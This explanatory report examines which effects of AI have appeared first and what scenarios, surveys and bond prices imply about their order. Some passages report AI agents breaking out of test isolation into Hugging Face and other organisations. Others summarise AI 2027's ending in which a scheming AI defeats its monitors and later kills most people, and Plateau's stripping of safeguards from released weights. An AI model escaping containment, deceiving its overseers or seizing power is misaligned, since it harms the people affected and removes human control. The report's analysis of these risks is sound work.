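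Forethought's tools have the same weakness. An AI that helps citizens organise can also help plotters, and better forecasts are as useful to a dictator as to a parliament. Because AI assistants could mislead their users, Forethought wants ways to measure which ones are trustworthy. It also prefers tools that aren't central to progress towards superintelligence. Such tools may be hard to find, because the best forecaster or negotiator may be the most capable general AI, and revenue from a larger market for it would fund its successor.

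*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that improving AI algorithms now might make the eventual explosion slower at its peak, because fewer easy improvements would be left. But the explosion would also start sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether this would speed up the danger or spread it out.

Nielsen doesn't reject the whole idea, but he wants independent people with different views to reassess each technology regularly. The clearest cases are existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft. Stockpiles of protective masks are much more like these than like a missile shield, and a government can buy them before anyone has used AI to design a disease.

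## Which effects of AI have appeared first so far?

Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the autumn of 2026, AI changed how programmers and mathematicians work, and technology companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. AI agents broke into the computer systems of real companies. Employers hired fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do, though AI may not be the main reason. The effects on total employment and output have been too small to see.

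Most of this fits the prediction that digital effects come before physical ones. The data centres do not fit, and some digital effects have been slower than predicted.

### Software, mathematics and hacking

An early effect of AI was to change how AI companies write software. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much of the work Claude did. If people wrote as much code as before and Claude added four lines for each of theirs, its share would be 80 percent even if nobody would otherwise have written those extra lines.

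Outside researchers find smaller changes. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in Python, a programming language. They applied it to more than 30 million code changes by 160,097 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of the Python functions in the United States. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* estimates that AI had raised productivity by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024. Only experienced programmers became more productive, although beginners used AI more.

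Newer AI coding tools have larger effects, but mainly on the amount of code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of AI use by more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who adopted a tool with similar developers. Tools that complete code as a programmer types raised the number of code changes by 40 percent. Agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the increase to 140 percent, and agents that work on their own to 180 percent. But according to MIT Sloan, developers completed only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. More new apps reached the app stores, but people did not download more apps.

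Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. In an illustrative calculation using that value in the weak-links formula, with coding and human work equally important at the start, 2.8 times as much coding yields 24 percent more finished software, and even unlimited coding would yield only 26 percent more. Downloads may understate the benefit, though, because a shopkeeper who has AI write a stock-keeping program has no reason to put it in an app store.

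Mathematics changed faster because a proof needs neither a laboratory nor customers, though probably few people outside the field have noticed. In July 2025 the best AI model solved about 5 percent of the hardest section of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of that section in September 2026. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many contain proofs that a computer can check, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the rest could contain errors.

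AI hacking has affected outsiders without their consent. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test that was supposed to keep them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines the attack. The same month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). These incidents support the argument that harms can skip the steps that delay benefits. But they began in the developers' own tests, so they are better evidence of what AI agents can do and how poorly companies contained them than of how much crime AI has caused.

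### Investment came before productivity

AI companies' revenue has grown quickly. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026) and more than $40 billion in August 2026 (The Business Times, 2026). Spending on data centres is far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is about 18 times OpenAI's annualized revenue in August, though not all of the investment is for AI.

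Huge physical investment in AI has come before broad gains in productivity. Most companies have yet to see a comparable return. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37 percent reported any effect of AI on their operating profit.

The ranking of effects by lag missed this for two reasons. It measures the delay from when AI gains an ability to when people act on it, but investors act on abilities they expect AI to gain, so they can start building years earlier. Digital products also depend on physical equipment, so someone has to build the data centres first.

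These sums do not settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because much of the $725 billion is speculative.

### How many companies use AI?

The US Census Bureau has the best figures on AI adoption. Its survey divides about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and asks each business to respond every twelve weeks, according to the National Academies. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* reports that 3.7 percent of firms used AI in September 2023, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports a share of 24.6 percent for the two weeks ending 4 October 2026.

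Part of that rise comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Since then it has asked about any business function, so a firm that uses AI only for its accounts now counts. Under the new question, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent less than eleven months later. At that pace, half of all businesses would use AI in late 2029. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI, which may make later answers harder to compare with earlier ones.

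AI adoption has slightly exceeded what businesses expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months.

Measured AI adoption also depends on whether one counts firms or people. By October, 40.7 percent of companies with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 23 percent of those with fewer than ten. Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) puts adoption weighted by employment at 32 percent in the first half of 2026. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of individuals who used generative AI for work in late 2025 at about 41 percent, when only 18 percent of firms reported using AI. Some employees probably use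 AI without telling the person who answers the survey for their firm.

A business that uses AI once in two weeks may not rely on it much. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small business owners who had attended the bank's training programme. Of those who used AI, only 18 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Some 84 percent reported no change in their workforce because of AI, while 6 percent had cut jobs and 5 percent had added them. These owners are not typical, since 86 percent of them used AI, but even among them AI had rarely changed the number of employees.

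### Has AI taken jobs from young workers?

The best-known evidence that it has comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

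Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10 percent. This left employment in the exposed groups 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

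Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their sample contains few small firms, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for how many graduates work in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes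 part of AI's effect.

### The rival explanation: remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them, both of which are harder remotely, so employers whose staff work from home may prefer experienced people.

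The two explanations are hard to separate because AI and remote work affect largely the same occupations. Financial analysts can work from home and use AI, while carpenters can do little of either. When estimated separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of around five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler estimate both effects together, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

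Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, by the Harvard economist David Deming, points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a New York Fed analysis that also linked unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI did not explain it.

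Timing is also a problem for *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on government employment records. It finds that employers in the industries and states most exposed to AI hired far fewer people aged 22 to 24 immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that employment of this age group there fell by 12 percent over ten quarters. Firms' use of AI can't easily explain an immediate fall, because so few had adopted it even ten months later. Employers might have hired fewer people because of what they expected AI to do, but other causes seem at least as likely.

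Remote work explains the later years less well. Most of the shift to working from home happened during the pandemic, yet the gap in the payroll records kept widening until June 2026. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the 18-point difference fell only to 15 points. One study measures the number of young people employed and the other measures juniors' share of new hires, so both could be right if remote work started the decline and AI prolonged it. Deming suggests that remote work and AI are connected, because remote work split office jobs into separate tasks that machines could read.

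There is little sign of a wider loss of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment across all ages grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, slightly less than in the whole sample. Recent graduates still have a hard time. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives their unemployment rate in the second quarter of 2026 as 5.6 percent, and says another 42 percent were underemployed, which usually means that they had jobs that don't require a degree. (The two percentages have different bases, so they can't be added.)

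### Losses can reach the statistics before gains

Even if AI created as many jobs as it destroyed, the losses might appear first. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, point out that payroll statistics quickly record job cuts at existing companies. But a new company may begin with a founder who works unpaid, then use freelancers, and hire its first employee much later. As computers spread, existing firms in the industries most exposed to automation began losing jobs in the early 1980s. New firms seem to have replaced some of those jobs later, though the evidence for this is much less certain.

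Across 72 American industries, Esposito and Zhang find no clear link between exposure to AI and either job losses at existing workplaces or job gains at new ones, up to the first quarter of 2026. In their model, a sudden 50 percent improvement in AI's efficiency would cut paid hours by 4.6 percent, which would have been visible in the data. If the same improvement were spread over seven years, hours would fall by only about 0.2 percent before recovering, a drop too small to detect in current payroll statistics.

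There are early signs of gains outside the payroll totals. Esposito and Zhang cite studies that find 10 to 20 percent more new firms formed in industries where AI can help with starting a company. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 5.1 percent in 2024, about twice the usual rate, but nobody knows how much of that was due to AI. Esposito and Zhang work for micro1, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, so they have an interest in the idea that AI creates work, though their point about the delay in the statistics doesn't depend on that.

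### Does the order match the prediction?

| Effect | When it became visible | Does it fit "digital before physical"? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer openings for beginners in exposed jobs | From 2022 | Unclear, because it began before most firms used AI |
| Boom in data centres | By 2025 | No |
| AI writes most of the code at an AI company | Between early 2025 and May 2026 | Yes |
| AI solves very hard mathematical problems | Between July 2025 and September 2026 | Yes |
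| AI agents break into real organisations | From April 2026 | Yes |
| A quarter of American businesses use AI | Autumn 2026 | Partly, since it took almost four years from ChatGPT |
| People use more software | Not yet | No |
| New medicines and household robots | Still mostly trials and small numbers | Yes |

AI's effects have appeared sooner when fewer people had to change what they do, and this explains the record better than whether an effect is digital. An AI company can let Claude write its code without asking anyone outside, and a mathematician can try a new model the afternoon it is released. Four rich companies can start a construction boom. But software reaches more users only if millions of people want another app, and a company that wants to reorganise its work around AI has to persuade its staff. This would also explain why AI agents could break into other organisations before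 most businesses had adopted AI.

The same order might not hold in a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI research had probably not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion by September 2026, so these years may show only how AI's effects arrive while its abilities grow at an ordinary pace. Slow progress gives companies time to adopt one ability before the next arrives. If several abilities arrived almost together, the effects with the shortest lags would appear first.

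Suppose that AI learns to do bookkeeping now and to shut down a power grid in three years. Companies take two years to replace their bookkeepers, while an attacker needs three months to prepare. The bookkeepers lose their jobs after two years, and the blackout comes more than a year later. If AI gained abilities ten times faster but these delays stayed the same, the blackout would come within seven months, while most of the bookkeepers still had their jobs.

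## What order do scenarios, surveys and markets imply?

AI's effects up to late 2026 came before any intelligence explosion, so claims about which changes would come first in a fast takeoff depend on forecasts. Some forecasters have written scenarios with dated events, and others have answered surveys. Investors also make implicit forecasts when they buy bonds.

### The order in AI 2027

The best-known scenario with specific dates is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its five authors, including Kokotajlo and Larsen, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. In October, OpenBrain's overseers must decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against them, and the story splits into two endings.

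In the "race" ending they keep using it, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. That is probably the last month in which people could have kept control, because officials trust the AI's advice and the systems meant to monitor it no longer work. Many people lose their jobs in 2028, but the government manages this so well that those people are happy to be replaced. New medicines appear every week. By the end of the year, factories in special economic zones are making a million robots a month. By late 2029 there are cures for most diseases, and people without work receive a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

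In AI 2027, people enjoy most of the benefits after they lose control but before they find out. This is possible only because the AI waits. According to the scenario, it loses almost nothing by starting to colonise space a few years later, while acting too early might let people stop it. If it had attacked at the end of 2028, it would have had a million new robots a month, but most of the cures would never have reached anyone.

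In the "slowdown" ending, the overseers return to a weaker AI whose reasoning they can read. Job losses accelerate in February 2028, and superintelligence arrives in April. Robots, cures for many diseases and the end of poverty follow by 2029 or soon after.

The timing of job losses also depends on what the company releases. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself in the first half of 2027, which protects jobs for a while. In July it releases a cheaper version, and companies almost stop hiring programmers. In a nine-month takeoff, delaying a release by six months can change whether job losses come before or after superintelligence.

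The date for cures is the hardest to believe. In the slowdown ending, cures arrive at most 20 months after superintelligence. Even if trials and approval took only the year Amodei assumes, that would leave at most eight months to discover and manufacture the drugs. Superintelligent officials help the FDA decide faster, but that doesn't shorten the trials.

Robots also arrive very quickly in AI 2027. OpenBrain buys and converts car factories, and AI 2027 estimates that a tenth of American car production capacity could make 100,000 robots a month. The story's figure of a million a month would be 12 million a year, compared with about 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, but it also includes vehicles and factory machines.

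Neither ending mentions life extension or includes early disasters from misuse. After warnings about AI-made biological weapons and mass disinformation don't come true, people in the story stop listening to new ones.

### How other scenarios compare

A blogger's scenario from early 2025 runs to 2040 and has a slower takeoff. By 2030, AI is far better than people at mathematics and programming, but people still make the important long-term decisions. Companies mostly stop hiring office workers rather than laying them off. Manufacturers ship 40 million humanoid robots in 2033. Clinical trials delay cures and longevity escape velocity until the late 2030s.

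*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers a more cautious set of five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly and whether one organisation or many control it. One scenario, Plateau, is a useful comparison with a fast takeoff because AI nearly stops improving before it reaches general intelligence.

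| Scenario | Superintelligence | Mass job loss | Robots at scale | Cures | Longer lives | Abundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race | December 2027 | 2028 | End of 2028 | Most diseases by late 2029 | Left out | Luxurious basic income by late 2029 |
| AI 2027, slowdown | April 2028 | From February 2028 | Planned for mid-2028 | Many diseases from 2029 | Left out | Poverty ends from 2029 |
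| Blogger's scenario | No clear date | Around 2030, mainly through a lack of hiring | 2033 | Late 2030s | Late 2030s | Enormous output by 2040, but billions of people still live badly |
| CFG, Plateau | Not by 2029 | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

In the first three rows, factories make robots in large numbers before doctors can cure most diseases. The gap is about a year in the race ending and about five years in the blogger's scenario, mainly because the blogger expects clinical trials to stay slow.

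Plateau shows how harm could come early without superintelligence. In one of its endings, a company releases the weights of a capable model, the files needed to run it. By December 2027 outsiders have removed its safeguards, and criminals then use it to attack retailers, logistics companies and local governments. In the other ending, large companies defend themselves well, and AI becomes an ordinary tool.

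A scenario can show that an order of events makes sense, but it gives little evidence of how likely that order is. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70 percent chance of following the previous one as described, the whole sequence has about a 17 percent chance. Agreement among several scenarios adds little evidence, because their writers share many assumptions.

### What the authors of AI 2027 have changed

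AI 2027 now carries a note explaining that 2027 was the single most likely year at publication, and that the median forecasts behind it were somewhat later. AI 2027 also says the rise from roughly the level of a research engineer to beyond all humans could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

This uncertainty affects the order of the changes as well as their dates. The nine-month gap between automated coding and superintelligence could shrink to less than two months or grow to almost four years. Few employers would have time to replace anyone in two months, but AI could take over a great deal of office work before superintelligence arrived if the gap lasted four years.

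At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that fully automates coding was late 2029. About three months later, AI Futures reported that he had moved it earlier. The revision moves the start of the takeoff, but by itself it doesn't alter which changes come first after that.

A deliberate slowdown could change the order much more. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen describes a plan to develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year, under an international agreement. Rodriguez and Cox describe a similar proposal called Plan A, which would pause AI in the mid-2030s once it outperformed top experts. Expert-level AI could then work on medicine and manufacturing for years before superintelligence existed. Plan A gives a plan like this only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

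### What surveys ask

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also produced the growth survey by Karger and colleagues, regularly asks more than 300 experts for forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the panel's first results, published in 2025, the typical expert expected AI to assist with about 18 percent of American working hours in 2030 and to use about 7 percent of the country's electricity. The institute also asked the experts what share of sales of recently approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI.

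These answers can't be put in order because each uses a different measure. For example, AI could assist with 18 percent of working hours without replacing anyone, and data centres would use electricity even if their owners had no customers.

Experts on the panel also gave about a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI invents new cancer treatments, beats every human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Because the question groups these achievements together, an expert can't say that AI would beat software engineers years before it invented the treatments.

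AI Impacts came closer to asking about order in its 2022 survey of 738 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. It asked some of them to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate the chance that the world's technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty.

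So most of these researchers expected a gap of more than two years between human-level AI and much faster technological progress. During that gap, AI could replace workers before most new inventions arrived. But the question was about technology in general, so we can't tell from the answers whether medicines would arrive before robots. The researchers also answered before today's AI agents existed.

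Small changes in a survey's wording can shift its forecasts by decades. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When it asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Taken literally, these answers imply that machines could do all the tasks in every job 69 years before they could do the jobs, although one would expect similar dates because jobs consist of tasks.

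### What forecasting sites ask

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has asked when AGI will arrive and whether anyone born before 2001 will live to 150. The second question can't show when a treatment for ageing will arrive. The oldest people alive are in their mid-110s, so nobody can reach 150 before about 2060, even if a perfect treatment appears tomorrow. Comparing that question with a forecast that AGI will arrive in the 2030s would make life extension look decades later than AGI, no matter when the treatment arrived.

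Another Metaculus question uses Christiano's test and asks whether world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one year. Forecasters have to judge the order of both events in the same future, but the question only compares two speeds of growth, not growth with cures or job losses.

### Why separate medians do not give an order

The order of two effects depends on when both happen in the same future. A median date describes one effect across all the futures that a forecaster considers possible, so sorting effects by their median dates may not show which would come first.

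Suppose there are five equally likely futures, and a forecaster has to predict when cures for most diseases and robots at scale will arrive. The table shows two ways to combine the same dates.

| Future (illustration) | Cures | Robots, if both depend on the speed of AI | Robots, if countries favour either medicine or factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 | 2032 | 2050 |
| 2 | 2031 | 2033 | 2051 |
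| 3 | 2034 | 2035 | 2032 |
| 4 | 2045 | 2050 | 2033 |
| 5 | 2046 | 2051 | 2035 |

In both cases, the median date is 2034 for cures and 2035 for robots. Cures come first in every future in the first case but in only two out of five in the second, so robots are more likely to come first in the second case even though their median date is later.

Publishing the whole range of dates for each effect would not solve this, since both robot columns contain the same five dates. Forecasters would have to say how the dates are connected, or which effect they expect first. A fast takeoff would probably bring many effects forward together, as in the first case, but choices about regulation and investment could still separate them.

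### What could interest rates reveal?

Investors have a reason to forecast carefully because they can lose money if they are wrong. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon.

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save today. Someone who expects to be dead has even less. In both cases people want to save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. A simplified version of the standard formula is

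r = ρ + θg + δ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of their consumption and δ is the yearly risk that everyone dies. The number θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1. With 2 percent growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 percent. The rate rises to 11 percent if growth rises to 10 percent, or if growth stays at 2 percent and the yearly risk of extinction rises to 8 percent. An investor who sees only the interest rate can't tell whether others expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

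Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real interest rates had generally been higher where people expected faster growth. They concluded in 2023 that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon, whether it turned out well or badly. An investor who disagreed could bet on higher rates and make money as soon as other investors agreed, even if a catastrophe followed.

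But a small probability can be hard to detect in interest rates. Suppose a ten-year bond would normally yield 2 percent after inflation, and that its payout would be worthless to the buyer if explosive growth or extinction came first. A 20 percent chance of this would raise the yield to about 4.3 percent, which investors would notice. A 5 percent chance would raise it to only about 2.5 percent, an increase that ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can also cause.

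Changes in bond yields right after an AI release might be easier to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors had come to expect slower growth, or to think extinction or a world without scarcity less likely.

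This is the opposite of what one would expect if each release had convinced investors that a takeoff was near. Perhaps investors had hoped for better models. There were also few releases to study, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. Even if AI caused the whole fall, the results can't show whether investors changed their minds about growth or about catastrophe.

Job losses make interest rates even harder to interpret. Workers who expect to lose their wages might save more, which would push rates down. If they expected job losses in two years and abundance in ten, they might save as much as possible now, so low rates would be compatible with expecting a fast takeoff.

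Bonds that mature in different years contain some information about timing. If five-year rates were normal but twenty-year rates were very high, investors would probably expect a large change between those dates. Share prices might help show whether they expected growth or disaster, because faster growth can raise future profits and extinction would end them. But shares could also rise well before goods became cheaper, because investors expected companies to replace their workers.

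### Could insurance prices date longer lives?

An annuity pays a fixed income until the owner dies, so it costs the insurer more if people live longer. With life insurance, the insurer gains when customers die later. If insurers expected a treatment for ageing soon, they should therefore charge more for annuities and less for long-term life insurance. Bond prices aren't directly linked to how long people live in this way.

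Interest rates could hide this signal too. Suppose an insurer promises a 65-year-old $10,000 a year after inflation and expects to pay for 20 years. At a real interest rate of 2 percent, it needs about $164,000 today, or about $274,000 if it expects to pay for 40 years. But if the same technology raises the real rate to 6 percent, it needs only about $150,000 for those 40 years. The annuity would become cheaper even though the insurer expected to pay for twice as long.

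Insurers also set prices largely from past death rates, and would be slow to account for an untested drug. Their prices are almost no guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to claim on a life insurance policy and insurers therefore have no reason to charge for that risk.

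## What evidence could test a claim about the order?

Surveys and bond prices provide little evidence about which effect of AI would come first. Forethought suggests some things to consider when guessing an order: which capabilities each effect needs, who is investing in them, how quickly people would adopt the result, and whether one technology implies that another already exists. To test the guess, we also have to say what would prove it wrong.

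### Turning a slogan into a testable claim

A testable claim about order names two effects, a threshold for each, an event that starts the clock, and a date by which the claim could fail. "Life extension comes before abundance" names two effects and nothing else. One way to complete it is:

- **Start:** a panel named in advance agrees that AI can do any job people do entirely by computer, for no more than the human wage.
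- **Life extension:** 100 million people are taking a treatment that cuts the death rate of people over 65 by at least a quarter in randomised trials.
- **Abundance:** the world's people receive ten times as many physical goods a year as in 2025, counted at 2025 prices.
- **Failure:** abundance reaches its threshold first, or life extension hasn't reached its own within 15 years of the start.

Cutting the death rate by a quarter would give people about the same risk of dying as people just over three years younger have now. Valuing goods at fixed prices ensures that abundance still shows up in the statistics when goods become cheap. Without the 15-year limit, someone could keep saying that life extension was about to arrive until one of the two effects appeared.

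Which change comes first can depend on the thresholds chosen. If life extension meant living to 150, abundance would almost certainly come first, because nobody could reach that age for decades. Abundance would also be more likely to come first if it only had to happen in one small, rich country. The panel might have to date life extension in hindsight, since trials may confirm the fall in deaths only after 100 million people have started the treatment. The claim should also have an expiry date, because the starting event may never happen.

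### Two timelines side by side

The next table measures the time to both effects from the same starting point. The factory figures follow Binder's model with half of output reinvested. Ten years is about today's median for trials and approval. The other figures are assumptions.

| Life extension (illustration) | Years | Abundance (illustration) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a drug and test it on animals | 3 | Develop robots that can do nearly all physical work | 2 |
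| Trials and approval | 10 | Build the first automated factories | 4.3 |
| Supply 100 million people | 1 | Double output four times, at 20 months each | 6.7 |
| Total | 14 | Total | 13 |

Abundance wins by one year. Small changes to the assumptions are enough to reverse that:

| Change to the illustration | Life extension (years) | Abundance (years) | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials and approval take 5 years | 9 | 13 | Life extension |
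| Regulators accept a surrogate endpoint at once, and trials and approval take 3 years | 7 | 13 | Life extension |
| Regulators accept the surrogate endpoint only in year 12 | 13 | 13 | Neither |
| Output doubles every 10 months | 14 | 9.6 | Abundance |
| Output doubles every 40 months | 14 | 19.6 | Life extension |
| The economy reinvests a quarter of output | 14 | 17.7 | Life extension |
| The economy reinvests four fifths of output | 14 | 11.8 | Abundance |
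| Trials and approval take 5 years, and output doubles every 10 months | 9 | 9.6 | Life extension |

A surrogate endpoint gets the drug to patients much sooner only if regulators accept it early. The campaign to have bone density accepted took twelve years. If a campaign for a measure of ageing took as long, the drug would reach patients only one year sooner than it would through ordinary trials.

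Reinvesting more of its output makes an economy grow faster but leaves people a smaller share. Output doubles every 40 months if the economy reinvests a quarter of it, and every 12.5 months if it reinvests four fifths. At four fifths, though, people get so little of the output that it has to grow 40-fold before they have abundance. Reinvesting even more would delay abundance.

With half of output reinvested, life extension comes before abundance if trials and approval take less than 2.3 + 4D years, where D is the doubling time in years. For a doubling time of 20 months, the limit is nine years. This assumes that the first drug works. If it fails, and researchers need another year to design a better one and ten more to test it, life extension arrives in year 25, later than abundance in any row of the table.

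### What history can and cannot show

Electrification is the usual example of a slow technology. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. By 1929 they supplied about 80 percent. In the 1920s, some forty years after the power station opened, manufacturing productivity grew by about 5 percent a year, several times faster than before. At first, factory owners had replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

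Streetcars switched to electricity much faster than factories did. The first large electric system in the United States opened in Richmond, Virginia, in 1888, and by 1902 nearly all American street railways were electric. A streetcar company only had to replace its horses, while a factory owner had to redesign the building. AI's effects so far have also come sooner where fewer people had to change what they did. The comparison fails if AI can redesign the factory itself, which electricity could not do.

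In the British industrial revolution, whether health or wages improved first depends on how large a gain has to be to count. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that real wages rose by 12 percent between 1780 and 1840 and by 123 percent over the next sixty years. Life expectancy in England rose from about 36 years in 1800 to about 40 by 1830, stayed there until around 1870, and reached about 48 soon after 1900. Health therefore made a small gain early, but wages began their large, lasting rise about thirty years before health did.

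That is weak evidence that a fast AI takeoff would bring more goods before longer lives. Crowded industrial towns spread disease, and for most of the period doctors did not know that germs caused it. AI would work on medicine from the beginning, and a takeoff would not require millions of people to move into slums.

American production in the Second World War shows how fast industry can change when a government insists. Car makers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942. The country built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years, while total industrial production only about doubled between 1939 and 1943. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941, finished its first bombers there in the autumn of 1942, and reached its target of one an hour in 1944. This looks much like Binder's forecast of a slow start for the whole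 economy and very fast growth in one new industry. But the United States began with millions of unemployed workers and many idle factories, and the government bought everything the factories made.

A new drug can reach mass use as fast as a new bomber factory can reach full production. Doctors in Oxford gave penicillin to their first seriously ill patient in February 1941, and the Allies had 2.3 million doses ready for the invasion of Normandy in June 1944. But penicillin's benefit was obvious within days, and the drug came before modern rules for trials. A drug that slows ageing would have neither advantage.

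Binder's method has a short record. His example is Leontief's forecast of American steel demand, which covered one material over five years in an economy that still depended on human workers.

### Measuring the bottlenecks

Current measurements of how long each step takes are better evidence than historical ones. HHS, the American health department, gives an average of 31 months for the non-clinical phase, before a drug's first human dose, and 95 months for clinical trials. If AI eliminated the non-clinical phase, it would save about a quarter of the total. But the figures come from a 2016 paper, so they can't show what AI has changed. Companies could provide a better test by publishing the dates when they chose each drug's molecule and when the first volunteer took it.

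Much of clinical development is spent waiting. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reports that the gaps between trials took 17 months, about 15 percent of the 9.3 years from the start of phase 1 to approval in 2024. Enrolling patients took 15.9 months. If each of the three phases took that long to enrol, gaps and enrolment together would make up almost 60 percent of the time, though enrolment is not all waiting, because the first patients are already taking the drug. AI might shorten the gaps and enrolment without any change in the law.

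Clinical trial timelines have so far been getting longer. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) reports that median enrolment took more than 16 months in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months.

A bet on such figures should name the edition that will settle it. The total for 2024 was 9.3 years in IQVIA's 2025 analysis but 8.9 years in later figures reported by Applied Clinical Trials. The order in the illustration above reverses at nine years, so a routine revision can change who wins the bet.

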